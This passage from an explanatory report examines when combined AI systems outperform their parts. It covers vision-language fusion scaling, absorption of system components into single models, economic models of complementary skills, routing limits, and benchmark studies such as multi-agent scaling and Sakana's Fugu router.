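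Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, studied the timing itself. They trained models with 189 million to 3.5 billion weights and fitted this formula to the loss *L*, separately for captions and for text:

*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *AD*<sup>−*α*</sup> + *σBN*<sup>−*γ*</sup>*ρΦ* + *CN*<sup>−*η*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of weights. *A*, *B*, *C* and the exponents are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs.

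- *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss that no amount of training removes.
- *AD*<sup>−*α*</sup> shrinks as the amount of training data *D* grows. Not all data counts equally. For predicting captions, a token of plain text is worth only 0.013 of a caption token, so it takes about 77 text tokens to teach as much as one caption token. For predicting text, a caption token is worth 0.44 of a text token.
- *σBN*<sup>−*γ*</sup>*ρΦ* is the effect of shifting the training mixture towards captions. The sign *σ* is negative for captions, which the model then predicts better, and positive for text, which it predicts worse. *ρ* rises from 0 to 1 with the share of captions in the mixture, and *Φ* rises from 0 towards 1 as training on the mixture continues.
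- *CN*<sup>−*η*</sup> shrinks as the model gets larger, whatever the mixture.

If a developer has a fixed amount of text and a fixed number of captions, the order of training changes only the third term, not *D* or *N*. Holding the captions back until the end raises their share of the final mixture, which increases *ρ*. When the share rises from 45% to 78%, *ρ* for text goes from about 0.08 to 0.27, so the damage to the model's language more than triples.

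The important result is the exponent *γ*. For captions it is 0.5, so the advantage of late fusion halves each time the model quadruples in size. For text it was 0.02, which Liew and colleagues treated as zero, meaning that the penalty is the same for large and small models.

They checked this by training models on 56 billion tokens in different orders. The table shows three of these orders, and lower numbers are better.

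| Schedule | Caption loss, 300 million weights | Caption loss, 1 billion | Text loss, 300 million | Text loss, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed from the start, 45% captions | 1.149 | 0.966 | 3.410 | 3.026 |
| Text first, then 78% captions | 1.049 | 0.903 | 3.534 | 3.159 |
| Text first, then captions only | 0.990 | 0.871 | 6.314 | 5.854 |

The advantage in caption loss between the first and last schedules fell from 0.159 in the smaller model to 0.095 in the larger one, reasonably close to the formula's prediction of 0.087. The middle schedule's penalty in text loss hardly changed, at 0.12 and 0.13. Training on captions alone at the end ruined both models' language, and Liew and colleagues exclude that case from the formula for text.

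Predicting captions better did not reliably help the models answer questions about pictures. On the MME test, the larger model scored 70.6% with early mixing, 70.9% with the middle schedule and 68.4% when captions came last. Late fusion seemed to help the larger model with questions about documents, so the paper's conclusion that it brings no tangible gains is slightly too strong. The harm late fusion did to language performance was clearer. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages, the larger model fell from 48.6% with early mixing to 45.7% with the middle schedule.

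If the formula held for a model with 100 billion weights, late fusion's advantage in caption loss would be only about 0.01. But the largest model tested was nearly 30 times smaller than that, and over 200 times smaller than GLM-5.2, the language model to which Lee and colleagues attached a vision encoder. Liew and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers may not apply to other data and designs.

The text penalty also arises only because training on captions changes the language model's weights. If a developer freezes the language model and trains only a connector in front of it, as in BLIP-2, its handling of plain text stays unchanged, though it may use pictures less well.

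Every model in this study, including the early-fusion ones, used SigLIP2, a vision encoder that had already been trained separately. Liew and colleagues report that popular open-weight models do the same. Their results are evidence for joining the encoder to the language model sooner, but they don't show that developers should stop reusing encoders.

### From system to model

Absorption can also start from a working combined system. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025, for CSET) describes how developers build a system around existing models, learn what works, and then train a model that does the same job with fewer parts.

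DeepMind's Go programs are an example of one network replacing two specialised ones. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. A search program combined their results to look several moves ahead. A year later, AlphaGo Zero had a single network with both outputs. It surpassed AlphaGo after 72 hours of training and used four of Google's AI processors, whereas AlphaGo had trained for months and used 48. AlphaGo Zero won a match between them by 100 games to none.

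Merging the networks probably helped, because both jobs depend on understanding the same position. However, AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely by playing against itself, without the human games that AlphaGo had started from, so its results do not show how much merging alone helped. It still used a search program to choose its moves, so the merged network had not absorbed the whole system.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, absorbed an instruction that users had been putting in their prompts. They had found that language models solved more problems when told to reason step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to reason this way without being told. Schiestle and Imbrie count such a prompt as part of a compound system, but adding a prompt to a model doesn't meet the stricter definition of composition, which requires different models or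 tools.

The change moved costs from training to use. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that raising the cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.15 could improve a model as much as raising its training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion. The extra 14 cents per query would add up to the $9 billion saved after about 64 billion queries, or more if the model with the larger training budget also cost more to run. A system that reserved long reasoning for hard questions would take more queries to reach that point, so routers would still be useful even after a model has learned to reason.

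Systems that look up documents show partial absorption. They usually use one model to find relevant documents and another to write the answer. OneGen, from researchers at Ant Group, does both with a single model, though the documents themselves stay outside it. Schiestle and Imbrie report that its results are competitive, but they had no evidence of wide adoption. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, trained its Command R models to work well inside such systems but kept separate models, Embed and Rerank, for finding documents.

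Schiestle and Imbrie chose these examples to show that absorption is possible. They did not count how many systems developers had tried and failed to absorb, or never tried to, so the examples don't show how common absorption is. They also describe the reverse, in which a new ability in a model leads people to build new systems around it. For example, looking up documents became useful once language models could make sense of material placed in their prompts.

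Results on two benchmarks in 2026 seem to follow the same path. Google's AI co-mathematician, which uses several agents, had early success on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came later. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, a system that Johan Land built around existing models preceded Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

Both cases are weak evidence that a general model absorbed the specialised parts. The two FrontierMath results come from different sets of problems, so the difference between the scores does not measure progress. In both contests, the later model may simply have been stronger. To establish absorption, OpenAI or Google would have to show that training taught the later model to do what the parts of the earlier system did. Google's maths agents may also have all run on the same weights, in which case they were never a combination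 of specialised models.

The successors may not have worked as single models, either. Deep Think is a mode of Gemini 3 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. One set of weights may do all the reasoning, but something still has to run the separate attempts and settle on an answer. If Astra could run code while it worked on the problems, its result came from a model with a tool. In both cases, it seems fair to say that a newer model needed less help from other models but still had some software around it.

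### Which parts stay separate

The cases suggest that a part is easiest to absorb when it is a stable skill, the developer has plenty of examples of it, and it depends on the same information as the rest of the task. Choosing a move and judging a position meet all three conditions. Better training would not remove the reasons for keeping other parts outside the general model.

| Part | Likely outcome | Reason |
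|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning | Absorbed | Developers can reward the behaviour in training |
| Models that do closely related jobs | Often absorbed | They can share what they learn about the same input |
| Vision encoders | Joined earlier, but often still trained separately | Finished encoders are cheap to reuse |
| Small models for easy or frequent tasks | Separate in use | They cost less to run, even if they began as copies of a general model |
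| Programs that run code or search through possibilities | Mostly separate | A model can learn when to use them, but they do exact work that it would do less reliably |
| Private or changing information | Separate | Owners restrict access, and retraining for every change is too expensive |

The vision encoder is the least certain entry. If a general model can learn to see just as well from raw pictures, as Shukor and colleagues' results suggest, the main reason to keep an encoder is that someone has already trained it. A developer training a very large model from scratch has less reason to reuse one than a small company with a downloaded language model.

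It is also unclear whether a general model will absorb the action generators used in robots. They already depend closely on the vision-language model, but an enormous model may be too slow to run as often as robot control requires. Developers could train everything together and still keep a small, fast section for movement.

In the biscuit assistant, one model can already replace the vision and language components, and it may later replace the speech component too. But a manufacturer can change its recipe or recall a batch after the model finishes training, so even a model that replaced all three components would have to look up the manufacturer's latest notices to warn the guest.

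## Why might a combination do what none of its parts can?

A language model that accepts only text can't process a photograph of a label, so adding a vision model gives it a new ability. It is harder to see why a combination should outperform its parts when each part can already attempt the whole task. Economists have asked much the same question about firms, and their economic models help explain when combining different skills helps.

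### When the weakest skill sets the limit

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model firms whose workers can be people or AI systems. In their example, a product needs both coding and writing. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. If *a* and *b* are a team's average skills at the two tasks, its competence *L* is their harmonic mean:

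*L* = 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. Either one working alone scores 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so it scores 5 overall.

The gain exists only because the product needs both skills. An ordinary average would give the coder, the writer and the team 5 each. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A coder who improved from 9 to 100 at coding would score only 1.98, while one who improved from 1 to 2 at writing would score 3.3.

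Combining specialists helps much less when they are well rounded:

| Skills of the two specialists | Each alone | Equal mix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0.1) and (0.1, 9) | 0.20 | 4.55 | 23 times |
| (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 1.80 | 5.00 | 2.8 times |
| (9, 5) and (5, 9) | 6.43 | 7.00 | 9% |
| (9, 8) and (8, 9) | 8.47 | 8.50 | 0.3% |

A generalist with a skill of 4 at both tasks would beat the coder or the writer alone but lose to the pair. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of mixed teams "mosaic intelligence". A generalist with a skill of 6 at both would beat the pair too, even though each specialist would still be better at its own task.

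This last result depends on averaging the skills, and the average could be too low or too high. If the coder did all the coding and the writer did all the writing, the product might deserve a 9 for both. If the writer misunderstood the code, the product might deserve less than 5.

The idea of a bottleneck goes back to Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer considers products that a single mistake can ruin. If *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the product's value that survives task *i* on average, output is proportional to

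*q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>*n*</sub>

Suppose one model gets code right 90% of the time and text 10% of the time, and another does the reverse. Either model alone completes both tasks 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. If each does only the task it is good at, the pair completes both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

The same multiplication makes long chains less reliable. If the biscuit assistant's vision, language and speech models are right 95%, 98% and 99% of the time, the assistant gives a correct spoken answer about 92% of the time, less often than its weakest model is right. A chain of twenty steps, each right 98% of the time, would succeed only 67% of the time.

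Kremer's model also implies that good parts are worth most alongside other good parts. Suppose there are two vision models and two language models, and one of each has a quality of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Pairing the two better models and the two worse ones gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.06, while mixed pairs give only 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90. The results for BLIP-2 don't fit this prediction, as its larger vision encoder helped the lower-scoring language model more than the higher-scoring one. This may be because a strong language model can predict details that a weak encoder missed, which multiplying the two qualities doesn't account for.

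### How coordination limits team size

A larger team can divide its work more finely, but its members also have more colleagues to keep track of. In a team of *m* workers, Imas and colleagues set the output per worker at

*L* × *e*<sup>1.75*m*/(1+*m*)</sup> × (1 + *m*)<sup>*y*</sup>/(1 + *m*)

where *y* is the team's average coordination ability. The factor with *e* is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly in small teams and then levels off. The factor (1 + *m*)<sup>*y*</sup> is the benefit of building on colleagues' work, and dividing by 1 + *m* accounts for attention spread over more people.

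When *y* is below 1, the loss of attention eventually outweighs the benefits. Output per worker peaks when the team has

1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

workers. The table shows this for a balanced team of coders and writers, whose *L* is 5. The fraction is no obstacle to the arithmetic, though a real team would need a whole number.

| Coordination ability *y* | Best team size | Output per worker at that size |
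|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 19.6 |

The workers' competence does not affect the best team size. If every worker became twice as good at coding and writing, output would double, but the best team at *y* = 0.75 would still have six workers.

The peak disappears when *y* reaches 1. At 1, output per worker keeps rising with size but levels off at about 5.75*L*. Above 1, it grows without limit, and in a large enough market a single AI firm produces nearly everything. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative". Just past the threshold, however, growth is slow. At *y* = 1.1, a team of about 1,000 would produce only twice as much per worker as a team of the same size at *y* = 1.

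Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, present these outcomes as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts. They concede that the formula is somewhat ad hoc. They leave open whether AI will pass the threshold, and in the measurements they cite, current AI teams are well below it.

They think AI could pass it mainly because copies of one model share the same weights and can give each other their complete working state. This applies much less to models that different developers trained separately, which lose information when they exchange text or use a connector. Copies coordinate more easily but have the same weaknesses, so a team of six coders still has an *L* of 1.8. A developer who wants complementary skills may therefore have to accept worse coordination.

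The six coders also show why a fair comparison needs equal effort. Each would produce 3.6 alone and 5.0 in the team, because even identical workers gain from dividing the work. In a balanced team of six, each worker produces 13.8. Mixing skills therefore accounts for the rise from 5.0 to 13.8, and comparing 13.8 with the lone coder's 3.6 would exaggerate its benefit.

A part can also be useful because it helps the others work together. Imas and colleagues add a coordinator who scores only 1 at coding and 1 at writing but has a *y* of 0.97. The team's average skills fall, but its total output rises from 82.7 to 91.0. A seventh specialist would have raised output to 95.0, but every specialist in the example already has a job. An orchestrator that is poor at every subtask might similarly improve a combined system.

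Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, derives a different threshold for a model in which pairs of agents do best on average when one goes ahead and the other gives way. Stable roles develop once the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long agents' identities last, how well they process signals, how accurate the signals are and how strong the shared conventions are. Puelma Touzel connects this to the hypothesis that general capability could arise suddenly among many limited AI agents. But the agents only choose between going ahead and giving way, so the result covers how they might divide up roles, not whether doing so would let them solve harder problems.

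### Choosing an answer or working one out

In Kremer's model, a product fails if any task goes wrong. But when several models answer the same question, one right answer may be enough, so the pool can look much stronger than its members even if none of them helps another.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each attempt six problems. "Perfect selection" means that somebody always picks a right answer if any model gives one. In the last column, the models work on each problem together.

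| Problem | A | B | C | Perfect selection | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | Solved | – | Solved | Solved |
| 2 | Solved | – | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 3 | Solved | – | – | Solved | Solved |
| 4 | – | Solved | – | Solved | – |
| 5 | – | – | Solved | Solved | – |
| 6 | – | – | – | – | Solved |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Perfectly selecting which member answers each problem gives the higher total score, but only joint work solves a problem that no member could solve alone. Whether the combination has a new capability therefore depends on how it does on the problems every member fails, not on its total score.

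Whether a combination does something none of its parts can also depends on what counts as one task. If the task is to pass an exam by solving five of the six problems, perfect selection does something no member can. A customer may care only about passing, but anyone asking whether a system can solve a problem that was previously out of reach must consider each problem separately.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) states this as a limit. If *β* is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong, no router, vote or cascade that returns one of their answers can score above 1 − *β*. In the table, *β* is 1/6 and the limit is 5/6. A system that writes a new answer can exceed the limit, so a higher score is evidence that the system did more than choose well among the models' answers.

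Developers often estimate the value of a pool of models from how often pairs of them fail together, but Chen shows that *β* can't be calculated from these pairwise rates. The two pools below illustrate why.

| Question | Models that fail in pool X | Models that fail in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools, each model fails half the questions, and any two models both fail one question in four. Yet picking the best model for each question would score 100% in pool X and 75% in pool Y.

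Chen tested 67 models on maths problems with open answers. The best model scored 83.6%. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, so a system that always picked the best model for each problem would have scored 94.8%. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. But when Chen gave models 79 of those questions without the answer options, there were 10 that no model got right. Multiple choice makes a group of models look better because at least one will usually guess correctly. If 52 models each chose at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right.

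Luck can inflate a combination's score on open questions too. Two copies of a model that solves every problem half the time would together produce at least one right answer 75% of the time, although neither has a skill the other lacks. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports that always choosing the better of two models' answers scored between 95.2% and 98.0%, depending on which single answer from each model the researchers kept. With repeated sampling, the pair's estimated advantage over its better member was only about 0.8 points.

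Some of these gaps are more than noise. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), perfect selection beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points on five benchmarks. Real routers fell well short of perfect selection, and on one test set much of the best router's shortfall remained when researchers collected ten answers from each model and used the majority result. *OrchSLM* (2026) offers a reason for such shortfalls. Adding a model can contribute right answers but also make wrong ones look better supported. Accuracy in that study typically peaked with three or four models, while the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly kept rising.

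Systems in which models exchange their work may also end up only selecting one model's proposal, even when they are designed to combine several. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on optimisation problems that a program could score. In some runs, one model received the others' proposals and had to combine them into a better one. On five of seven tasks, it copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at combining ideas.

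### Combining skills inside one model

A single model can also combine skills it learned separately. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used artificial tasks so that they would know exactly which combinations the training data contained.

Each input was a list of functions followed by a string of six symbols. Some functions replaced every symbol according to a fixed table, and others rearranged the string. With a shorter string, "add one to each digit, then reverse the order" would turn 123 into 234 and then into 432.

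In one setup, the list had five positions, each with four functions of its own and the option of doing nothing. The model therefore had to learn 21 functions, counting "do nothing" as one. There are 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 combinations if each function stays in its usual position, and 21<sup>5</sup>, or about 4 million, if any function can appear anywhere.

After training on a small share of the combinations of functions, the transformers could carry out many combinations they had never seen. They did better on new combinations when they wrote down the result of each step. But if a function had always appeared in the same position during training, they failed on some combinations that moved it.

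A large model may be capable of tasks that nobody would expect from testing its skills one at a time. This makes it harder to credit a new capability to a combination of models, because the best of them might have managed the task alone if it had worked step by step. A fair comparison should also test that model alone and let it work this way.

Separately trained models may not combine as easily as the functions in this experiment. Every function took in and produced the same kind of string, so the output of one was always a suitable input for the next. Separately trained models usually lack such a common format. They would probably also fail with unfamiliar orders, since a component may perform poorly on input unlike its training data, as the GLM-5.2 connector did on questions about several pictures.

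*Multi-Agent Constraint Factorization Reveals Latent Invariant Solution Structure* (2026) notes that no general theory explains why a single model of similar capacity could not always match a group of interacting agents. The example with coders and writers doesn't address this question because it fixes their skills in advance. A developer who can keep training might improve the coder's writing instead of adding a writer.

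### Three conditions for a new capability

Together, these models suggest that a new capability needs complementary skills, an interface that carries the necessary information, and a way to detect errors. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) similarly lists reasoning, access to information, communication and verification as the places where collaboration between language models could break down.

The parts of a system have complementary skills if each can do something that the task requires and the others do badly. Models with different training data or developers may not have complementary skills, because they can still fail on the same problems. The parts also have to work towards the same result. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of ten agents made guesses and learned only whether the group's result was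 too high or too low. Groups did better only when their members both took different roles and adjusted to the common target.

Each part of a combined system must pass on the information the next part needs. Suppose a packet could contain any of eight oils, all equally likely, and the vision model labels each of them "vegetable oil". However well the language model reasons, it can then assign only a one-in-eight chance to groundnut oil. But sharing everything can remove the differences that made the combination worthwhile. Ann and colleagues found that models produced more similar solutions after reading each other's complete proposals.

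The two models in Kremer's example succeed 81% of the time together and 9% of the time each alone, but this advantage depends on the interface between them. If what the second model needs survives the handover 90% of the time, the pair's success rate falls to 73%. If it survives less than 11% of the time, the pair does worse than either model alone.

Error detection matters most when the individual steps are unreliable. Suppose a checker detects every failure in the coding, the handover and the writing, and the system repeats a failed step once. If the second attempt is independent of the first, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the success rate for the whole task rises from 73% to 97%. A checker that catches only half the failures would raise it to 84%. One model working alone with the perfect checker would reach just 19%, so most of the gain still comes from the complementary skills.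 If every step were 99.9% reliable, the system could do without a checker.

A second attempt often repeats the first mistake, and finding an error can be as hard as avoiding it. Ann and colleagues compared debates between different models with debates between copies of one model. One task was to choose valuable items within a weight limit. A critic can easily see that a selection is too heavy and remove something. The different models produced a valid answer in all ten runs, and the copies in only two of ten. Another task was to find a large set of numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. Finding three that break the rule means searching many combinations. The copies produced a valid answer in six of ten runs, and the different models in none.

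## How often do combined systems gain new capabilities in practice?

In a few controlled experiments, two models together have done something that neither could do alone. Evidence from products and realistic tasks is harder to interpret because researchers usually report average scores, often let the combined system use more computing power than its parts, and rarely check whether it solved any problem that every part had failed to solve.

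### Tasks that need both parts

*LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) describes a task that requires two skills, split between two language models. The researchers assigned a different whole number to each of 25,000 made-up short strings of letters, called keys. They trained a small model to replace the keys in a sum with their numbers, for example turning K1 + K2 − K3 into 10 + 22 − 24. A larger model could do arithmetic but had no information about the keys. The combined system had to go directly from the keys to the answer, which in this example is 8.

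The small model replaced keys correctly 98.1% of the time but got only 4.2% of ordinary sums right. The larger model got 73.7% of ordinary sums right and none of the sums with keys. When joined, the two models got about 84% of the sums with keys right. This was better than the larger model did on ordinary sums, perhaps because the training that joined the models also gave them practice with sums of this kind.

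To join the models, the researchers trained new layers that let the larger one use the small one's internal results at several points, much as Flamingo's inserted layers let a language model use pictures. The method, called CALM, left both models' original weights unchanged. The training examples covered only 20% of the keys, but the system could also handle the other 80%, so it had learned to get numbers from the small model rather than just memorising the examples.

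The combined system used more computing than either part because both models run for every answer. This hardly matters here, since the larger model could not work out what a key stands for by making more attempts. A more serious objection is that the larger model might have gained the same capability, which both parts lacked, if the researchers had taught it the keys directly. Both models also came from Google's PaLM 2 family, which may have made them easier to join than models from different developers.

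On more realistic tasks, CALM mostly improved accuracy. Adding a model trained on less common languages raised scores by up to 13 points on tasks such as translating those languages into English. Adding a programming model raised scores on code tasks by 40% over the larger model alone. Bansal and colleagues describe this result as on a par with fine-tuning the whole larger model.

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that Trinh and colleagues described in 2024, combines a language model with a program that proves geometry theorems. The program derives everything that follows from a diagram, but many proofs need an extra point or line that the problem does not mention and the program cannot add. The language model suggests one, the program tries again, and they repeat this until they find a proof or run out of attempts.

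The deduction program alone solved 14 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the full system, which added a language model, solved 25. The best simple substitute for the language model was a set of hand-written rules for adding points and lines, and with those the program solved 18, seven fewer than the full system. The language model could not finish a proof by itself, because it only suggested points and lines to add. The full system used far more computing than the program alone, but running the program longer adds nothing once it has derived everything it can. However, the language model was trained on artificial proofs that the deduction program helped to produce, so the two parts were not developed independently.

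*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a more recent test of whether two separately learned skills work together, with much worse results. Each skill was a block of 20 learned embeddings that the researchers placed before the input to a frozen language model. One block made the model move the first digit of a number to the end, so that 26647378 became 66473782. Another made it swap neighbouring digits, which would turn that result into 66747328. Other blocks edited the name or the total in a short record.

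When the researchers put two blocks into the same prompt, the model rarely applied both. Average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6% across seven setups. When they ran the model twice, applying the second block to the written result of the first run, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The two runs took roughly twice as long for the digit tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra computing and how much from writing down the intermediate result.

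Training a skill alongside its intended partner solved the problem only for that partner. On two of the models, this raised the median accuracy in one run to 98.0% and 95.3%. The researchers then replaced each partner with a different block that did the same operation and was at least 90% accurate by itself. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, a failure that testing the replacements only by themselves would not have revealed.

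These blocks all ran on a single frozen model, so the results do not apply directly to separately trained models. But they suggest that the interface between parts can fail even when the skills are complementary and each works well alone. Ordinary text was sometimes a better interface. When the researchers wrote the record-editing skills as instructions with worked examples, the largest model was nearly as accurate using both skills in one run as it was using two runs. The difference was within ten points for 16 of 18 pairs of skills that edited different parts of the record.

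### 260 comparisons of agents and teams

Realistic tasks seldom divide as neatly as keys and arithmetic. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every system the same prompts and tools and tested five designs:

- A single agent does everything.
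- Independent agents work separately, and a final step puts their results together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also contact each other directly.

Nine models and five designs give 45 configurations on each of four benchmarks. The other two benchmarks had 40 each because one model was no longer available, which brings the total to 260. The table gives average scores in per cent, with changes relative to the single agent.

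| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
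| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. The best result was a rise of 28 percentage points in financial analysis, and the worst was a fall of 40 percentage points in the Minecraft task, from 56.8% to 17.0%.

Kim and colleagues examined the agents' records to explain the contrast. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, all at the same time. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches in sequence and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team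 used much of its budget on messages about a job that was really a single task.

Gains faded as the single agent got better. The researchers estimated how the benefit of more agents depends on *P*, the single agent's score, as

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is in standardised units, so that 0 is an average score. The benefit reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that, their formula predicts that adding agents does harm. The rule agreed with 94% of 16 cases from the two software benchmarks.

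The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. Some tasks are also exceptions to the averages in the table. On office tasks, the single agent scored 62.9%, but a decentralised team still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, the single agent scored only 34.4%, but a centralised team did much worse.

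The study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams, where an orchestrator checked the work. These figures estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produced, and do not compare numbers of wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%, so independent teams made 1.18 times as many errors as a single agent, and centralised teams about the same number. The amplification figures support the case for checking, but the independent teams were a weak comparison because the study did not take even a majority vote among their answers.

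The full statistical model has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in scores on unseen configurations (*R*² = 0.373). A much simpler version, using little more than the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches an *R*² of 0.360. The full model is more useful for choosing a design, since it picked the best one for 87% of unseen configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based only on the AI model's capability. The full model predicted scores poorly on a benchmark that the researchers had left out entirely.

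The systems may also not have used equal computing. Kim and colleagues state that each had the same budget, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. But they report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, although both succeeded about 46% of the time. Those figures imply that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, part of the gain in financial analysis may come from extra computing, and the teams' poor results on other tasks are worse than they appear.

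The study mainly tested coordination. Most teams consisted of copies of one model with different assignments, so any complementary skills came only from those assignments. The results are good evidence about the drawbacks of dividing work but weak evidence about what a specialist could add.

Adding more copies can also look efficient per agent while using more tokens overall. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running on one of the Kimi models, build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which the researchers call the optimum, but total tokens kept rising. For example, if four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 80,000 each, the larger team would use fewer tokens per agent but 60% more in total. This part of the study did not measure the applications' quality, so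 it cannot show whether the extra tokens were worthwhile.

### Sakana Fugu

Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, launched in June 2026 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, come closer to a test of specialisation. Customers use each product as if it were one model, but both combine models from a pool developed by other companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

Fugu is a router. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers started with a small language model and added a part that gives each model in the pool a score. To train it, they ran every model several times on questions with known answers. They then turned each model's success rate *r* into a target share, using

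*p*<sub>*j*</sub> = *e*<sup>*r*<sub>*j*</sub>/*τ*</sup> / ∑<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sup>*r*<sub>*k*</sub>/*τ*</sup>

where *τ* controls how strongly the router favours the best model. Suppose three models solve a problem 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and *τ* is 0.3. Their shares are then 67%, 24% and 9%. In a second stage, the developers tried out many slightly altered versions of the router on whole programming tasks, averaged the most successful versions and repeated the process.

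Fugu selects a model at each turn, so several models can contribute to one long task. In one example, GPT-5.5 began merging two versions of a program, and Fugu switched to Claude Opus when a conflict appeared.

Fugu-Ultra is an orchestrator that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies the task, the model that will do it and which earlier results that model may use. Within a plan, a model sees only those results from the other models' work. Sakana AI found that without this separation, later models followed the first model's approach and added little, much as Ann and colleagues' models copied the best proposal.

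During training, a plan received a reward of 0 if the software could not interpret it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer and 1 if it led to a right one. The reward included no penalty for using more steps or more expensive models.

The table shows the scores alongside the best of the three named models.

| Test | Best of the three models | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 69.2 (Opus) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
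| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 78.2 (GPT) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 88.5 (Gemini) | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder contest problems) | 88.4 (GPT) | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 49.8 (Opus) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 84.2 (Opus) | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.3 (Gemini) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
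| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.9 (Gemini) | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 74.3 (GPT) | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 94.8 (GPT) | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Fugu-Ultra beat all three models on seven tests, tied on one and lost on three. Fugu also won on seven but lost on four. On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 10.2 points lower than Opus alone, so a router that always chose Opus would have done better.

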